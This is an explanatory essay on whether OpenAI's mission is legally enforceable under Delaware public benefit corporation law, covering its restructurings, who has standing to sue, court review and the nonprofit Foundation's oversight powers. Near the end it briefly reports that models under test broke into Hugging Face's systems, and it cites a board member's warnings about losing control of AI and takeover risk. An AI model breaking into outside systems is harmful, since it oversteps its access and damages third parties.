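# How enforceable OpenAI's mission is under Delaware public benefit corporation law

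## OpenAI's path from nonprofit to public benefit corporation

OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a charity. Its mission, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI Group PBC has run the business since 28 October 2025. It is a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit, the interests of the people it affects, and a public benefit named in its founding document. The original charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI Group.

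A mission legally binds a company only if someone can sue and obtain a remedy when the company departs from it. OpenAI changed its legal form in 2019 and again in 2025, and both changes affected who might be able to do this.

### Charities, companies and lawsuits

A charitable nonprofit has no owners to take a share of its surplus, and its founding document commits its assets to a purpose. Its beneficiaries are usually too numerous or scattered to sue, so the state's attorney general represents them. The beneficiaries of OpenAI's charity are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

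Unlike a nonprofit, a for-profit corporation has owners, called stockholders, who invest in hope of a return. They elect the directors and vote on a few large matters such as mergers, but the directors manage the business or hire the people who do. The law of the state where a corporation is incorporated sets its directors' duties. OpenAI is based in San Francisco but incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware law applies.

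Directors of charities and ordinary companies owe fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act for someone else's benefit. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the organisation rather than for themselves or an outside party. A charity's directors owe that loyalty to its charitable purpose, so a director who turns down a billion dollars to protect the purpose may be fulfilling this duty. Directors of an ordinary company who did the same would need to explain how the refusal helped the company and its stockholders in the long run.

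Standing is the right to bring a particular claim to court. A ChatGPT user who believes that OpenAI has abandoned its mission will ordinarily lack standing, however good the evidence. When directors harm a corporation, the claim against them belongs to the corporation, but the directors decide whether it sues. The law therefore allows a stockholder to bring a derivative suit on the corporation's behalf, usually against its directors. Any money recovered normally goes to the corporation.

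### A charity that took on investors

Not For Private Gain (2025), an open letter published that April, says that OpenAI's founders, among them Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Greg Brockman, feared that Google would build AGI first and then answer to its shareholders for what it did with it. Lawyers, AI experts, nonprofit groups and former OpenAI employees signed the letter, which opposed the restructuring OpenAI was then planning.

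The founders set up OpenAI as a charity with unusually strict governing documents. Its December 2015 certificate of incorporation, attached to OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) for California's charity regulator, ruled out "the private gain of any person", barred the corporation from issuing stock and dedicated its property "irrevocably" to its purposes. If the charity closed, whatever remained after its debts would go to another charity or to a government. The bylaws in the same filing made the serving directors the only members, with the sole right to elect and remove directors, so nobody outside the board could vote them out.

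OpenAI's first certificate did not contain today's mission. It gave the charity's specific purpose as funding the research, development and distribution of AI technology for the public's benefit, and it mentioned neither AGI nor safety. *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission* (OpenAI, 2024) dates the present wording to 2019, along with a plan to pursue it "primarily by attempting to build safe AGI". The one-line mission omits the word "safe", though Delaware's Department of Justice describes the mission as including the safe development and distribution of AGI. Anyone who wanted to enforce the one-line version on a point of safety would also have to argue that unsafe AGI cannot benefit all of humanity, which is not a hard argument to make.

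The charity raised $137 million in cash donations over the years, but by 2019 it estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion. OpenAI (2019) therefore announced a "capped-profit" company, OpenAI LP, which could take investment. First-round investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and everything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. The company raised over $100 million in its first round and then $1 billion from Microsoft.

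The company's operating agreement and its management structure both put the mission ahead of profit. The agreement, which set the terms between the company and its investors, provided that the company's duty to the mission and to the OpenAI Charter would "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". Every investor and employee had to agree to this priority. The Charter is OpenAI's published statement of the principles by which it pursues its mission, and it includes a promise to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious rival that comes close to AGI first. The nonprofit wholly owned OpenAI GP LLC, which had the power to run the business. Only a minority of the nonprofit's board members could hold a financial stake, and only members without one could vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

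An update to the Not For Private Gain letter (2025) explained why the contract and management control depended on each other. The contract gave the business the same primary duty as the charity, and management control let the charity's board carry out that duty. Because the attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise the board, their oversight could extend through it to the business. This reasoning is coherent, but its proponents had an interest in making the old structure look strong, and they were working from published extracts because OpenAI had not released the full operating agreement.

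### The plan to end nonprofit control, and its reversal

Investors came to dislike the arrangement. OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in late 2024, and The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* reports that the money would turn into debt unless the company converted to a more conventional form without profit caps. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on 9 October 2024, after news of a conversion plan.

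OpenAI published the plan on 27 December. The capped-profit company would become a PBC with ordinary stock and would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would receive shares and hire staff for charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science. OpenAI's main reasons were that investors at the scale it now needed wanted conventional equity, and that the existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of those financing the mission. The 2019 agreement was meant to impose that restriction on the board.

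The dispute that followed was about whether a very rich charity with no say over AGI would serve the mission better than a poor one in charge of it. OpenAI expected its nonprofit to become one of the best resourced in history. Not For Private Gain replied that no sum of money could do more for the charity's purpose than control of a leading AI company. The letter also argued that, under the plan, the attorneys general would lose their power over the business, and only stockholders, who have financial reasons to prefer profit, could sue over the balance between profit and public benefit.

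On 5 May 2025, OpenAI announced in *Evolving OpenAI's structure* (OpenAI, 2025) that the nonprofit would keep control after all. It attributed the decision to conversations with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. OpenAI would still go ahead with the PBC and would remove the profit caps. Altman told employees that the caps had made sense when one AGI effort looked likely to dominate, but not in a world with many AGI companies.

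However, the meaning of "control" had changed. The nonprofit, which had managed the business itself, would now choose the people who managed it, and those people would owe the duties of PBC directors. Not For Private Gain pressed this point within days. A director appointed by the charity has the same duty to balance profit against purpose as one appointed by investors, so if the charity fired a director for favouring profit, the replacement might feel bound to decide the same way. The group asked the attorneys general to have the mission-first term of the old operating agreement written into the new company's certificate of incorporation.

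The critics got part of what they had asked for. OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025, and its commitments to both attorneys general include a clause that requires OpenAI Group's directors to consider only the mission when they deal with safety and security issues. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a statement of no objection, and California's, Rob Bonta, told Fortune that his office would not go to court against the plan. The critics' *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (Not For Private Gain, 2025) called the result a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan but a significant downgrade from the management control that the nonprofit had held before.

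### Who owns OpenAI Group

When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26% of OpenAI Group, a stake worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation also received a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The Foundation controls OpenAI Group through a special class of shares that lets it appoint every director, rather than through its 26% stake.

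Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's view that 26% was too little for the profits the nonprofit gave up, and that a deal at market value would have left it with more than half. The percentages also matter for enforcement, because Delaware law lets stockholders sue over a PBC's balancing duty only if their holdings are large enough.

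These stakes have probably changed since October 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reported new investment from Amazon, Nvidia, SoftBank and others, with $35 billion of Amazon's money conditional on a stock-market listing or a technological milestone. If all $122 billion buys new shares and the valuation includes that money, older holdings would shrink by about a seventh, and the Foundation's stake would fall from 26% to roughly 22%. No published figure confirms this. Microsoft's annual report for fiscal 2026 still puts its stake at 27% and $135 billion, the same as in October 2025, according to *Microsoft wyjawia, ile zarobił na partnerstwie z OpenAI* on the Polish site CentrumXP. The Foundation's first tax filing since the restructuring gives only dollar values as of 31 December 2025, with $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion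 in rights to shares. A New York Times report, carried this December in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), gave no percentage newer than OpenAI's own 26%.

### Four questions and a hypothetical

Whether a mission binds the company that professes it comes down to four questions.

1. What do the directors owe? They may have to put the mission first, or weigh it against other things, or merely be free to consider it.
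2. Who can sue if they fall short?
3. How strictly would a court review the decision? A judge may ask only whether the directors were honest, informed and free of conflicts, or may go further and examine whether the decision itself was right.
4. What could the court order? It might block a decision, undo it, award money, or do no more than declare that the directors broke the law.

A weak answer to any one of these questions can undo strong answers to the rest. A strict duty has little effect if the only people with standing would rather see it broken. Even when someone with standing is willing to sue, the suit achieves little if the court defers to the board or acts after the damage is done.

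In the critics' view, the 2019 structure did well on all four points. The business owed its first duty to the mission, and the attorneys general could enforce that duty through the charity. On review and remedy, Not For Private Gain quoted Delaware case law under which an act that poses "a palpable and identifiable threat" to a charity's goals is outside the corporation's powers. Such an act is not binding, even if directors with no personal interest in it approved it. This was advocates' reading of the law, and it applied more clearly to the charity's own acts than to the daily decisions of a company beneath it. The critics still used this reading as the standard for judging everything that came later.

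Suppose that OpenAI Group has a new model ready except for its safety tests. The staff checking whether the model could help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen want six more weeks, and their early results are inconclusive. A rival will launch a comparable model on Monday, and OpenAI Group's sales team expects several large customers to sign with whichever company ships first. The board has to decide whether to release the model now or finish the tests. The Foundation, an attorney general or a worried member of the public may object that releasing it now puts the mission second, while stockholders may object that waiting wastes their money.

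## What Delaware law requires of a public benefit corporation, and who can sue

The Delaware General Assembly created the PBC in July 2013 through *Senate Bill No. 47* and loosened several of the rules in 2020. The current rules are in sections 361 to 368 of the Delaware Code, under *Public Benefit Corporations*. Under section 361, a PBC is an ordinary Delaware corporation except where these sections provide otherwise. OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation changes some of the default rules, but the rest still apply.

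### What the directors owe

Section 362 requires a PBC's certificate to name at least one specific public benefit. It defines public benefit broadly, as any positive effect, or any reduction of a negative one, on people, communities or interests other than the stockholders as stockholders. OpenAI's aim of making AGI benefit all of humanity easily qualifies.

Section 365(a) lists three interests that directors must balance, but gives them no weights or order of priority. Yosifon argues in *Director Primacy to the Hilt in the Public Benefit Corporation* that "balance" here means pondering the relative importance of different things, which is a matter of ethics rather than arithmetic. A board could therefore repeatedly give the public benefit little weight and still truthfully claim to have balanced the three interests.

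The requirement does change how directors can justify their decisions. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) explains that directors of an ordinary corporation must justify helping the public by its long-term value to stockholders. PBC directors can accept a lower profit to benefit the public and record that reason in the minutes.

### How a court reviews the decision

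Under section 365(b), directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. Someone injured by an OpenAI product may have another kind of claim against the company, but cannot sue the directors for failing to balance the interests the statute lists.

The same subsection gives directors a safe harbour against stockholders. A director satisfies the fiduciary duties if the decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The last condition is a very low bar, since it is met if even one sensible person might have approved the decision. Greco and Guarnera compare the safe harbour to the business judgment rule, the presumption under which Delaware judges leave honest, informed business decisions alone.

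Section 365(c) mainly protects directors from having to pay damages. It works with section 102(b)(7), which lets any Delaware corporation provide in its certificate that directors will not personally pay damages for breaching the duty of care. Such a clause cannot cover disloyalty or bad faith, so a plaintiff who wants damages has to prove one of those. Section 365(c) makes that very difficult because, unless the certificate provides otherwise, a failure to balance counts as neither if the director had no conflict of interest. Owning the company's stock is not by itself a conflict. Companies originally had to opt in to this protection, but since 2020 it has applied automatically.

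Yosifon reads section 365(c) as protecting directors even from claims that they failed in bad faith to oversee the company. But the section's text limits this protection to damages and to the company's power to cover its directors' legal costs, so a court could still find a breach and order the company to stop.

### Reporting, and leaving PBC status

Section 366 requires a PBC to give its stockholders a statement at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit. The board chooses the objectives and measures, and assesses its own success. The public has no right to see the statement, and no outsider has to check it. Goodwin's *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Solidifies Delaware's Status* (2020) contrasts this with many states' stricter requirements, such as public annual reports and third-party evaluations. A Delaware company can adopt either voluntarily.

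A PBC can also give up its status. The 2013 act required two-thirds of every class of stock, including non-voting shares, to approve deleting or changing the public benefit. Sullivan & Cromwell (2020) explain that the 2020 amendments lowered the vote for leaving PBC status from two-thirds to a majority of the outstanding shares. By default, then, a board can propose deleting the public benefit, and a majority can approve the change and end the balancing requirement. OpenAI's own documents make this harder. Section 363 now does little more than bar mergers between PBCs and nonstock nonprofit corporations, so OpenAI Group could not absorb the Foundation by merger.

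### The ownership threshold

Section 367 covers who can sue to enforce the balancing requirement. Under the 2013 version, stockholders with at least 2% of the shares "may maintain a derivative lawsuit". For a company listed on a national stock exchange, the minimum was 2% of the shares or $2 million worth of stock, whichever was less. Because the wording referred to derivative lawsuits, a stockholder below the minimum could argue that it didn't apply to direct suits, and that they could still sue in their own name to stop an unlawful decision.

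The 2020 amendments kept the numbers but closed that gap. Plaintiffs may now bring "any individual, derivative or any other type of action" to enforce the balancing requirement only if they together own enough stock on the day they sue. The section has no exception for public officials. Latsonas (2026) writes in *The Punctilio of Humanity* that Delaware's attorney general could in principle sue if OpenAI deviated from its duty to humanity. A claim under section 365(a) would seem to fail, because an attorney general owns no shares. The attorney general's authority over the charity is a firmer basis for a suit.

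The Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion in October 2025, which implies that the whole company was worth about $500 billion and a 2% stake about $10 billion. Meeting the 2% threshold has become more expensive with each new valuation.

| Value of OpenAI Group | Cost of 2%, while unlisted | Share that $2 million buys, once listed |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion (October 2025) | $10 billion | 0.0004% |
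| $852 billion (2026 funding round) | $17 billion | 0.00023% |
| $1.25 trillion (target, December 2026) | $25 billion | 0.00016% |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported on 1 December that OpenAI was trying to raise up to $20 billion. At the last valuation, which comes from the same article, even an investor who bought the entire round would get only about 1.6% of the company, too little to sue alone.

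Plaintiffs currently need 2% of OpenAI's shares to sue. An initial public offering (IPO), in which a company first sells shares on a stock exchange, would lower that threshold to $2 million of stock, which is less than 2% of any company worth more than $100 million. OpenAI had filed confidentially for an IPO by June 2026, according to *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026). EconoTimes now expects the listing in the first half of 2027.

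OpenAI publishes no complete list of its stockholders, but the likely candidates are these:

- The Foundation easily qualifies, and its own charitable purpose gives it a reason to enforce the mission. Since it appoints OpenAI Group's directors, though, replacing them would usually be quicker than suing them.
- Microsoft also qualifies. It is both an investor and a business partner, so a suit to delay a product would probably cost it money. It would have more to gain from a suit claiming that the board gave up too much profit for the mission, which the balancing requirement also allows.
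- Amazon, SoftBank and other large investors may hold 2% or more. The $35 billion that Amazon promised on certain conditions would buy about 4% at the $852 billion valuation. Their financial incentives resemble Microsoft's.
- Current and former employees could pool their shares, since section 367 counts the plaintiffs' holdings together. Some of them care a great deal about safety, but they would need to assemble at least $17 billion of stock, and winning could lower its value.

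Section 327 also requires a stockholder who brings a derivative suit to have owned shares at the time of the alleged wrong. If OpenAI Group were listed, a fund that bought $2 million of stock the day after a model's release could not bring such a suit over that release. The plaintiff must also first ask the board to bring the claim, or show that asking would be futile, usually because most directors have a personal stake in the decision. Section 365(c) makes futility harder to show, because directors who are unlikely to owe damages have less reason to protect themselves.

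### The first court decision

The first published opinion interpreting PBC directors' duties came thirteen years after Delaware enacted its PBC statute. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook of the Delaware Court of Chancery issued it on 29 July 2026 in *Drakes Landing Associates L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management L.P.*

The case concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students. Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) explains that MPower needed at least $17 million in cash by the end of January 2025 to comply with its loan terms. Two lenders that already owned 25.5% of its stock offered new financing. In return, they wanted the right to convert their debt into shares at $2.25 each, compared with $15.50 in the company's last funding round, in 2021. Conversion would give them almost 85% of the company. A committee of three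 independent directors approved the deal, and other stockholders sued because they thought the committee had not looked hard enough for a better one.

Under *Revlon*, a 1986 case, directors who sell control of an ordinary corporation must seek the best price reasonably available. Cook held that PBC directors have no such duty, because section 365(a) requires them to weigh more than price. He suggested that judges might still ask whether a PBC board's balancing was within a range of reasonableness, a stricter test than the business judgment rule. He did not decide whether that test applied, since the safe harbour was enough to dismiss the case.

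The plaintiffs had to plead facts that would defeat the safe harbour. They conceded that the committee was disinterested and attacked only its search for a better price. Morrison Foerster's *Delaware Court of Chancery Examines Fiduciary Duties* (2026) notes that their complaint used the term "public benefit" once, to describe what type of company MPower was. They later argued that the committee had done no balancing, but Cook rejected this as conclusory and too late. He treated the condition about persons of sound judgment as a test for waste. Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026) explains that waste requires a company to receive essentially nothing for what it gives up.

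Cook also wrote that plaintiffs who call a board uninformed must show that it was uninformed about all three interests. Morrison Foerster thinks this could let directors defend themselves by showing that they considered any one of the three, though it still advises boards to consider them all. On that reading, a board could study revenue, ignore the public benefit and remain protected. Cooley warns instead that a record covering only the financial side leaves a board exposed. It says MPower's directors won because of what the plaintiffs failed to plead. Cooley's reading fits better with a duty to balance all three interests, but no later decision has settled the point.

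No court has yet decided whether a PBC's directors gave its public benefit too little weight, let alone ordered a remedy. *Drakes Landing* was a dispute about price, and Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI concerns the original charity rather than section 365.

### Is the duty toothless?

In May 2025, Not For Private Gain called a PBC's obligation to its public benefit "toothless in practice". One of the letter's signatories was Michael Dorff, a law professor at UCLA who wrote a book about PBCs. Project Liberty's *The new trend in tech* (2025) quotes the Vox writer Kelsey Piper's similar view that these obligations are "for all practical purposes, unenforceable". The critics' argument goes roughly like this:

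1. Directors only have to balance, so the law never requires them to put the public benefit first.
2. The people who are supposed to benefit cannot sue. Only large stockholders can.
3. Large stockholders usually invest for profit, so they have little reason to enforce a duty that may cost them money.
4. If one of them did sue, the court would probably defer to the board. Dorff told Project Liberty that such suits are very hard to win without bad faith or a conflict of interest.
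5. No reported case has ever enforced the duty.
6. A board that favours profit therefore has little to fear from the courts.

The statute requires directors only to balance the public benefit with stockholders' financial interests and the interests of others affected by the company, and it does not let the public sue. *Drakes Landing* has since strengthened the case that courts will defer to directors. The absence of successful suits is weaker evidence. Yosifon takes it as a sign of how secure PBC directors are, which is plausible, but stockholders have also had few opportunities to sue cheaply. The $2 million ownership threshold for suing applies only to listed companies, and Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* counts nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs that are listed or plan to be. OpenAI is also an exception to the argument that stockholders have little incentive to enforce the public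 benefit, because a charity is one of its largest stockholders.

Some corporate lawyers value the PBC form because it protects directors who choose the mission. Wachtell Lipton (2026) sees "substantial protections" for them in *Drakes Landing*. For instance, a PBC's board could reject the highest bid for the company if the bidder would abandon the mission. This protection would help OpenAI's directors equally whether they wanted to put safety first over investors' objections or to put profit first.

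The Grunin Center's *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law, 2025–2026* describes how two PBCs used this freedom. Early in 2026 Anthropic, a rival AI company, refused a Pentagon contract because it wanted protections against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI then signed its own contract, which it said had stronger guardrails than the one Anthropic had been negotiating. The Grunin Center concludes that the PBC form was not a constraint in this case. This is unsurprising, since the balancing requirement lets directors reach opposite decisions.

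Listing is also a good answer to critics who worry that only profit-seeking investors can enforce the duty. Pension funds, foundations and wealthy individuals can afford $2 million of stock, and some might sue on principle. They would still face the safe harbour, though, and to bring a derivative suit they would have to buy their shares before the decision they wanted to challenge.

Courts can also issue injunctions, which are orders to do something or to stop doing it. The limits on damages do not affect this power, so a judge could block a decision even if the directors would never owe money. However, a director within the safe harbour has not breached the duty, so injunctions are useful mainly against directors who were uninformed or had a conflict of interest.

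It is a slight exaggeration to call the default rules "toothless", because under them a large enough stockholder has a chance of winning a suit against a board that never considered the public benefit. The stockholder has almost no chance against a board that considered it carefully and chose profit.

### The release decision under the default rules

Suppose only these default rules applied, and OpenAI Group's board had to choose between releasing its new model and finishing the safety tests. The directors discuss the inconclusive early results and the customers at stake, then vote to release on Monday. They are informed, and none has a personal interest beyond owning OpenAI stock. The company gains customers, so the decision is not waste.

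A suit over that decision would almost certainly fail. The waste test depends on what the company receives, so the danger to everyone else hardly counts. A judge might apply the words "ordinary, sound judgment" differently if the directors had strong evidence that the model would help someone kill thousands of people, but the early results here are inconclusive. The safe harbour would protect the directors equally if they instead waited six weeks and stockholders sued over the lost sales.

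The outcome could be different if the directors approved the release without asking whether the tests were finished, because a plaintiff could argue that they were not informed about the public benefit. That argument might fail under Morrison Foerster's reading of *Drakes Landing* if the directors had studied the sales figures, but under Cooley's reading the plaintiff would have a credible case.

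That plaintiff would still need to own 2% of OpenAI Group's stock and persuade a judge before Monday to stop the release. After the release, a court might order the company to withdraw the model, but the directors would probably owe nothing. A safety tester who resigned in protest and owned a few thousand shares could not bring the claim without finding other stockholders to make up the 2%.

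## What OpenAI's certificate and nonprofit parent add

OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation goes further than Delaware's default rules. It forbids the directors to weigh profit against the mission on safety and security issues, and it gives the OpenAI Foundation special shares that let it decide who the directors are. OpenAI also promised the attorneys general of Delaware and California that a committee of the Foundation's board could stop the release of a model.

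### The safety clause

The safety clause follows the mission in Article III of the certificate. On "safety and security issues related to the OpenAI enterprise", the directors "must solely consider the Mission" and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of ...", as quoted in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* by two Harvard legal scholars, Fried and Reiter (2026). On everything else, the directors balance the same three interests as the directors of any PBC.

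The clause limits which reasons the directors may act on but leaves the decision to them. A board that released a risky model would comply if it honestly believed that the release was best for humanity. It could also try to justify considering money by arguing that revenue pays for safety research, or that a company that falls behind its rivals cannot influence how they build AGI. Not For Private Gain points out that a 2025 OpenAI policy submission described the mission as if making useful AI tools were the main way to achieve it. Almost any product launch would serve the mission under that description.

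In its Charter, OpenAI promises to help a safety-conscious rival build AGI. OpenAI told both attorneys general that OpenAI Group would use the Charter's principles to carry out the mission. But Not For Private Gain notes that the promise to help a rival is missing from the certificate, where it would have to be to bind the company legally.

Under the clause, directors who follow it also meet their fiduciary duties, and neither they nor the company's officers can be liable for doing so. An investor could still challenge the clause itself, because section 365(a) requires PBC directors to balance the three interests and does not let companies opt out. The drafters seem to have expected this challenge. The clause begins by reciting that the board has "considered the appropriate balance" of those interests, which presents the mission-only rule as the result of balancing. The California Attorney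 General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), or California agreement, also describes the clause as consistent with section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law, which lets a certificate modify a board's usual power to manage the company.

If the clause is valid, courts might review safety decisions more strictly than other decisions, because the statutory safe harbour protects directors when they balance competing interests, and on safety issues they have none to balance. Judges would probably still defer to the board's opinion of what is good for humanity, but minutes and emails could show whether the directors took sales into account. Damages would also be easier to obtain than under the default rules. Under section 365(c), a failure to balance is not bad faith, but Delaware courts generally do treat deliberate disregard of a known duty as bad faith. Directors who were only careless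 would still owe no damages, because Article VIII of the certificate shields them. No court has ruled on any of these points.

### Which issues count, and who could sue

Nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly what the clause covers. Not For Private Gain (2026) points out that OpenAI has never published its interpretation of "safety and security". The California agreement partly answers the question by applying the clause to everything the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee does in that role. If the committee takes up a matter, OpenAI Group's board can hardly call it ordinary business. Otherwise the board decides whether the clause applies, and a judge would review that decision only if someone sued.

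A test for dangerous biological knowledge is clearly a safety issue and the price of a ChatGPT subscription is not, but many important decisions are harder to classify, such as lobbying against a safety law or signing a contract with the Pentagon. Fried and Reiter expect safety issues to arise in many AI projects, which would let directors ignore profit much of the time. Not For Private Gain is less confident. In 2025 it regretted that the clause did not explicitly cover lobbying, and in 2026 it asked OpenAI to disclose whether the committee had reviewed the Pentagon contract.

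The law is also unsettled on whether a plaintiff needs 2% of the stock to enforce the clause. Section 367 applies that threshold to suits "to enforce the balancing requirement". A small stockholder could argue that the threshold doesn't cover a suit to enforce the safety clause, because the clause forbids balancing. Delaware courts treat a certificate as a contract between a company and its stockholders, so the plaintiff could frame the suit as a contract claim. OpenAI Group could reply that the clause is how it strikes the balance section 365(a) requires, as the opening recital suggests, and that the legislature meant to keep small stockholders from suing over a PBC's purpose. Fried and Reiter mention the threshold only in connection with balancing.

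The small stockholder seems to have the better argument from the text, since section 367 refers to one particular requirement and the clause imposes a different one. If a court agreed, an employee with a few shares might have standing, though members of the public still would not.

### The Foundation's powers

The Foundation holds OpenAI Group's Class N shares, which let it appoint every director and remove any of them. One such share is enough to keep a majority of the votes in director elections, according to Fried and Reiter. Under the California agreement, OpenAI Group also needs the Foundation's written approval to do any of the following:

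- amend Article III, which contains the mission and the safety clause
- amend its corporate governance guidelines
- sell the company or its material assets
- issue more Class N shares
- create other stock that can vote on directors, with an exception for some Class B shares
- change the certificate or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the holder of the Class N shares

Under Delaware's default rules, the board and a majority of stockholders can delete a corporation's public benefit. At OpenAI, they also need the Foundation's consent, because the Foundation can veto changes to Article III. The Foundation could give up its Class N shares, but that decision belongs to its own board.

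The Safety and Security Committee handles individual decisions. It can require OpenAI Group to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models", even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. OpenAI also promised a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over OpenAI Group's actions on safety and security. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on OpenAI Group's board, but he can attend all its meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get.

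Outsiders cannot check the full extent of these powers because OpenAI has not published the contract or the resolution that gives the committee its authority. The nonprofit's board adopted that resolution on 15 September 2024.

Other stockholders can also remove directors, by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Fried and Reiter say that only shares outside the Foundation count towards the two-thirds, while Not For Private Gain assumes that the Foundation's shares count too. With the October 2025 stakes and one vote per share, Fried and Reiter's version requires holders of about 49% of the company to agree. Not For Private Gain's requires about 67%, or nine-tenths of the shares outside the Foundation. Microsoft could block a removal under either version because it held more than a third of the stock outside the Foundation.

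Fried and Reiter think this power has "little bite" because the Foundation can immediately choose the replacement. Not For Private Gain warns that investors could use it against directors who seem too devoted to the mission. The threat of removal might make a director more cautious, but investors cannot install their own replacement.

### What changed from the old structure

These powers replaced the nonprofit's direct management of the business under the 2019 operating agreement.

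| | 2019 structure | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security decisions | Nonprofit manages, mission comes first | OpenAI Group's board considers only the mission; the committee can halt a release |
| Other business decisions | Nonprofit manages, mission comes first | OpenAI Group's board balances; the Foundation can replace directors and veto some transactions |
| AGI, once built | Reserved for the nonprofit to govern | No special right for the Foundation |

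Not For Private Gain treats the loss of control over AGI as especially serious. Under the old terms, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, so the nonprofit could have decided not to sell AGI at all. Fried and Reiter, by contrast, consider the two structures "very similar", since the people in charge are still free to sacrifice profit. Not For Private Gain focuses instead on whether those people must put the mission first, and outside safety and security they no longer have to.

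### Does nonprofit control make up for a weak duty?

In principle, the Foundation has a reason to enforce the mission and the power to do so without going to court. But enforcement depends on the Foundation being willing to act against the company, and there are several reasons to doubt that it would.

Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board of OpenAI Group, which they are supposed to supervise. When the restructuring closed, all of them except Kolter did, so they could not have dismissed that board for neglecting the mission without dismissing themselves. Not For Private Gain argues that if these directors are loyal mainly to the company, the Class N shares will do more to protect them from investors than to protect the mission. It cites a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering special voting rights to fend off a takeover by Elon Musk.

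OpenAI defends the shared directors as a way "to avoid fragmented governance" and to let the mission and commercial success advance together. This argument has some merit, because directors who attend both boards' meetings know more about the business than outsiders would, and two hostile boards could paralyse the company. But it is weaker when mission and profit conflict, which is when the Foundation's powers matter most.

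OpenAI agreed that within a year a second director would serve only on the Foundation's board. By September 2026 it had not designated one, according to Not For Private Gain. In July it had added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. Both run companies that are large enough customers to be profiled on OpenAI's website.

The Foundation also makes money when OpenAI Group does. It holds a 26% stake and the warrant, which gives it more shares the further OpenAI Group's share price rises past the tenfold mark. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the committee towards speed. A delay of a few weeks would barely affect a share price 15 years away, though a policy of frequent delays might. The old structure had a similar problem, since the nonprofit was entitled to all profits above the investors' caps. The money would go to charity rather than to the directors, but people who run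 a charity can easily persuade themselves that humanity needs it to have more money.

Finally, the committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have staff to help them oversee OpenAI Group. The Foundation did not make its first full-time hires until March 2026, and it still had no chief executive by that September. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in Musk's lawsuit that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that OpenAI Group is the part that "ensures safety". The Foundation could fix the staffing problem itself. Under the California agreement, OpenAI Group must provide the people and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board decides any disagreement about this.

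### How the Foundation has used its powers

Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Such evidence has since appeared. Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. He also said that nobody had pushed back.

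This shows that the committee is more than a formality. But the public doesn't know which models it delayed, for how long or why, so it's unclear how the committee behaves when a delay is expensive. It is not known to have permanently blocked a release. The public also doesn't know what the committee was told before OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models under test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

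In its September 2026 report card, Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI compliant on the Foundation's power to appoint directors and the committee's power to halt releases, but "potentially noncompliant" on the safety clause, resources for the Foundation and the independence of OpenAI Group's directors. These are advocates' ratings based on public information, and several relevant documents are secret. The ratings are consistent with the group's view in November 2025, when it welcomed the Foundation's new powers but warned that their effect would depend on how OpenAI used them.

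The Foundation's board gained a more independent member that same September when Paul Christiano, known for early work on training AI models with human feedback, joined it and the Safety and Security Committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He said his appointment was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. In November he said of AI companies' work on better algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now", as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.

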